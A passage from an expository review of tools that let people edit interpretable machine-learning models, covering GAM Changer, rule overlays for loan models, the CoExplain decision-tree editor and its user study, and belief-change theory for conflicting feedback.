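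Two of the five raised the score for low debt anyway. One wanted the curve never to rise with debt and expected other features to account for inexperience, while the other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third kept the pattern but smoothed out small bumps, and a fourth wanted to consult finance experts before changing anything. The exercise had no correct answer to judge these edits against. One participant worried that anyone could add any relationship they liked.

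Several participants already altered models in less visible ways, such as dropping features or training many versions until one showed the expected trends. GAM Changer at least records each edit with a note of the reason, and lets the user reverse it. An auditor can then see that someone changed the curve for debt and ask why.

Engineers can also build expert knowledge into a model before training it. *ParamBoost* (2026) fits additive models under constraints, such as a rule that risk must never fall as a feature rises. The data still determine the curve within those limits, which may suit the participant who thought retraining was more objective than editing by hand. However, the version that the paper claims is more accurate than other additive models has no constraints.

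Curves are harder to check when features interact. If working hours matter less in farming than in other jobs, the model needs a surface that depends on both hours and occupation. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces learned by common methods are so irregular that practitioners can't compare them with what they know. Koike instead restricts each surface to a single smooth peak. On six datasets, the restricted model was about as accurate as additive models without interactions and came close to the accuracy of those with them. The restriction makes surfaces easier to inspect, but an expert who believes that risk peaks in two places could not draw a surface with both peaks.

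### Rules laid over an existing model

Users can edit word weights and curves directly only if the model is simple enough. In *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021) leave the existing model unchanged and store the user's corrections as rules on top of it. In their loan example, a bank approves applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree. The bank then lowers the age limit to 26, but the model has learned from decisions made under the old policy.

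A loan officer edits the age in the displayed rule. For a 28-year-old who meets the other conditions, the software would proceed as follows.

1. Ask the model, which refuses the applicant.
2. Find that the applicant satisfies the new rule but not the old one.
3. Change the applicant's age to 31 in a copy of the application, and ask the model again.
4. Approve the loan if the model accepts the copy.

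This turns a what-if test into a correction. If the model still refuses the copy, the bank can let the refusal stand, which Daly and colleagues call a soft constraint, or follow the new rule instead, which is a hard constraint. Under a soft constraint, the model can still use information the rule leaves out, such as missed payments. But a soft constraint can also preserve the old policy by accident, because the copy combines the age of a 31-year-old with the shorter credit history of a 28-year-old.

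Like the memory for concept corrections, the rules apply to future cases without retraining, so a new policy can take effect before the bank has any examples of it.

Daly and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with simulated feedback. Between rounds of retraining, soft constraints did better than the model alone, and they usually worked better than hard ones. The exception was noughts and crosses, where simple rules completely determine the right answer. Soft constraints also did badly when the model was trained on only 2% of the data, because rerunning a poor model on an altered case does not help much.

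The simulated user was unusually well informed. Its rules came from the full dataset, which would include the test cases, and the researchers ensured that no two corrections contradicted each other. A real loan officer would know the new age limit but probably not a set of rules that fits the bank's data so well.

### Editing a neural network as a decision tree

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, introduced CoExplain, which lets users edit a neural network by way of a decision tree. The system offers three functions:

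- **Read.** The software trains a decision tree to imitate the network's outputs and shows it as a flowchart.
- **Write.** The user changes the flowchart, and the software turns it back into a neural network.
- **Enhance.** The software retrains that network on data and shows the result as a revised flowchart, which the user can accept in full, in part or not at all.

Suppose a decision tree approves applicants with an income of at least 50, approves anyone else with savings of at least 20, and refuses the rest. When the tree is converted to a network, the first layer has two units for each test, one for "yes" and one for "no". The second layer combines the tests along each path with max(0, p + q − 1), which equals 1 only if both p and q are 1. The output layer adds up the paths that lead to the same answer and limits the total to 1.

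An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 30 fails the income test but passes the savings test. The path to approval through savings gets max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and the other paths get 0, so the network approves the loan, as the flowchart does.

This conversion is exact only if each test gives 0 or 1, although Chen and colleagues call it exact. Training requires a smooth function, so they replace each test with a curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1. If the applicant has an income of 49.5 and savings of 19.5, the flowchart refuses the loan. The paper's formulas give approval 0.38 and refusal 0.24, so the network approves it. The mismatch affects cases near the thresholds, and its extent depends on the units of the features.

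Users can choose how much the software may revise. If they allow only new thresholds, it adjusts the numbers in the tests and nothing else. If they also allow a new structure, it can add, remove or rearrange tests. Training then minimises

L = L(data) + λ_b × L(behaviour) + λ_t × L(structure)

The first term measures errors on the data. The second grows as the revised tree's predictions differ more from those of the user's tree, and the third grows with the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Users set λ_b and λ_t with two sliders, and they can lock a threshold they don't want the software to change.

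The help with thresholds addresses a problem seen in an earlier study, where 14 students often knew which features should matter but not where to put the cut-off. Experts may have the same difficulty. An estate agent might know that a larger living area raises a house's price, but not the exact size at which a model should switch from "low" to "high".

### The CoExplain experiment

The main study had 43 students from one university, in fields including psychology, business and medicine. They worked with three models, which predicted whether a person's income, a house's price or a patient's risk of heart disease was high or low. Fifteen students could only read the model's rules, 14 could edit them by hand, and 14 could edit them with CoExplain's help.

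The researchers split each dataset into two parts that followed somewhat different patterns, for example by separating men from women. They trained the original model on one part and derived guideline rules from the other. All the students received the guideline rules as background knowledge, so they had a reason to disagree with the original model. For 20 cases in each task, the students predicted the output of their group's model, first without its rules and then with them. The table shows how often they were right.

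| Task | Rules in view? | Read-only | Manual editing | Assisted editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | No | 66.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Income | Yes | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House price | No | 61.6% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| House price | Yes | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease | No | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Heart disease | Yes | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

The students who could edit the rules did significantly better than those who could only read them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a known effect in education, that people remember what they produce better than what they read. But the groups were predicting different models. The editors predicted a model built from rules they had written or accepted, while the readers predicted one that contradicted the guidelines they had just learned. Anyone would find a model built from their own rules easier to predict. To isolate the effect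 of writing rules, a study could ask readers to predict a model built from another student's edits.

On house prices, the displayed tree agreed with the network in about 97% of cases, so a reader who followed it step by step would almost always have been right. Readers were right only 61.9% of the time, no better than without the tree. Some found parts of it illogical, such as a branch where more bedrooms led to a lower price, and may have trusted their own judgement instead. A clear and faithful explanation is not enough if people disregard it when it conflicts with what they believe.

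The researchers also measured the models that resulted.

| Measure | Read-only | Manual editing | Assisted editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the data behind the guidelines | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Accuracy on the original model's kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Edits separating the model's tree from the guidelines | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Time spent editing, in minutes | not applicable | 7.18 | 3.36 |

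Editing appears to have brought the models closer to the guidelines, but the overall effect on guideline accuracy was not significant and differed strongly between tasks. The students were also given guideline rules that came from the data used in this test, so a student who copied the rules into the editor would have scored well without knowing anything about houses or hearts. The measure shows that people can transfer a given rule into a model, which is useful, but not that they can find a model's errors.

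On the original kind of data, manual editing lowered performance by 19.1 percentage points. This is probably because CoExplain builds a new network from the user's tree instead of adjusting the original one, so it loses anything the original had learned that is not in the tree. Retraining with assistance recovered about half of the loss. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on which data future cases will resemble. The researchers say the guidelines represent incomplete textbook knowledge and the original data represent the real world. On that reading, the edits made the models worse.

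An edit can therefore add a user's mistake to the model as easily as it corrects an existing one. Assistance is only a partial safeguard. Students accepted about 90% of the suggested changes, sometimes because they felt unsure. For example, a pharmacy student accepted a new threshold for maximum heart rate because the numbers were unfamiliar. Others resisted when the software dropped a feature they considered important, such as the number of bedrooms. The study cannot show how often either reaction was right.

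Chen and colleagues also compared editing with labelling. In a simulation of the heart disease task, an engineer would need labels for 148 of the 460 cases to match CoExplain's results. At 6.6 seconds each, this would take about 16 minutes, compared with 3.36 minutes of editing. The labels came from the guideline rules. The editing time excludes the time needed to work out such rules, and a doctor may be able to diagnose 148 patients without being able to write down a rule that covers them.

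Each task had only four or five features, and the trees had at most four levels. The students were lay users, although a few had medical training. The researchers leave open how domain experts would use the system and whether they would want to express their knowledge as decision trees.

### When feedback contradicts what the system holds

A correction often conflicts with a past decision, another explanation or another expert's correction. Kulesza and colleagues made it a principle that a system should always honour the user's feedback. Rago and Martinez (2024) argue in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* that whether it does should depend on who gives the feedback and when. They draw on belief change, a branch of logic that studies how to add new information to a set of beliefs without creating contradictions or discarding more than necessary.

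One approach represents a classifier with two kinds of rule. Some rules record its answers for individual known cases, and others are general explanations that may be only roughly right. The user gives feedback by adding a new rule. Suppose a bank's system has approved applicants with high income and low debt, and its general explanation is "approve anyone with a high income". A loan officer adds "refuse anyone with high debt". No known applicant has both high income and high debt, so the new rule conflicts with the general explanation but not with any past decision. How this conflict is resolved could depend on the stage of the project.

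| Stage | What has priority | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Development, with one user | The feedback | Accept the officer's rule, and limit the explanation to people with high income and low debt |
| Evaluation, by a small group | Neither | Keep the past decisions, and narrow either the explanation or the officer's rule |
| After release, with many users | The existing rules | Keep the explanation, and refuse people with high debt only if their income isn't high |

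The extended version of the paper works through similar conflicts, including feedback that contradicts both a known case and a general explanation. If that feedback has priority, the system may have to change the recorded case too.

Belief change theory states its requirements as postulates, and Rago and Martinez examine how well five of them suit the three stages:

- **Success.** The system accepts the feedback in full. This suits development, but later stages need weaker versions that allow it to accept part of a rule.
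- **Inclusion.** The system adds nothing except the feedback. This is often too strict, because it prevents the system from rewriting an explanation in a narrower form.
- **Consistency.** The feedback must not introduce a contradiction into rules that had none.
- **Relevance.** The system removes an existing rule only if it conflicts with the feedback.
- **Uniformity.** If two pieces of feedback conflict with the same existing rules, the system keeps the same existing rules in both cases.

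Accepting only part of a correction has its own risks. If an officer's rule applied to everybody but the system adopted it only for an ethnic minority, the result would be discriminatory. The system should therefore show experts which part of a correction it accepted.

CoExplain's sliders already settle some of these conflicts by setting how far the data may override the user's tree. Belief change makes the choice of priority explicit, but it doesn't establish who is right. A mistaken rule that contradicts nothing can enter the system at any stage, including after release.

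Rago and Martinez propose a theory, but they did not build a system or test the theory with users. Their method revises only the rules that describe the classifier, so after several corrections the bank's rules could predict a refusal for a loan that the model still approves. They suggest measuring this gap and using it to decide when to retrain. They analyze one new rule at a time, so their work does not yet cover several loan officers sending conflicting corrections over months.

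### Images and text

Each of these methods needs inputs that mean something to the user. A doctor can redraw the curve for temperature, but a curve for the brightness of one pixel would be useless. EluciDebug works with text because its classifier only counts words. In most current language models, the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so no single bar could represent its weight.

A system can extract named measurements first and then let people edit the rules that use them. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Software measured features such as heart rate and the length of each part of the heartbeat. No cardiologist edited the rules, and the researchers used rules from a textbook in place of a user's edits. The resulting networks predicted 21 diagnoses with 92.02% accuracy. This may overstate their performance,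 because most patients have few of the 21 conditions and a model that always answered "absent" could also score well. The networks scored 0.836 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The dermatologists who corrected concept scores could also have changed how much each concept counted towards the diagnosis if the concept bottleneck model had combined its concepts with an editable tree or set of curves. They would still have depended on the network that detects the concepts, and leakage could still have distorted the scores.

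Size is another obstacle. The networks in the CoExplain study had about 150 units, while a full tree with ten levels would need 20,460 units. A computer can handle that easily, but the tree would have 1,024 leaves, too many for a person to check. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing large models into smaller parts that people can edit separately, though they have not yet tested this with users.

They also suggest having a language model propose edits to the tree. In their example, the proposed tree uses two names for the same feature, "hours-per-week" in one branch and "working-hours" in the others. Software can catch a wrong name before it builds the network. A plausible but wrong threshold would pass that check, so the user would need to know enough about the subject to reject it.
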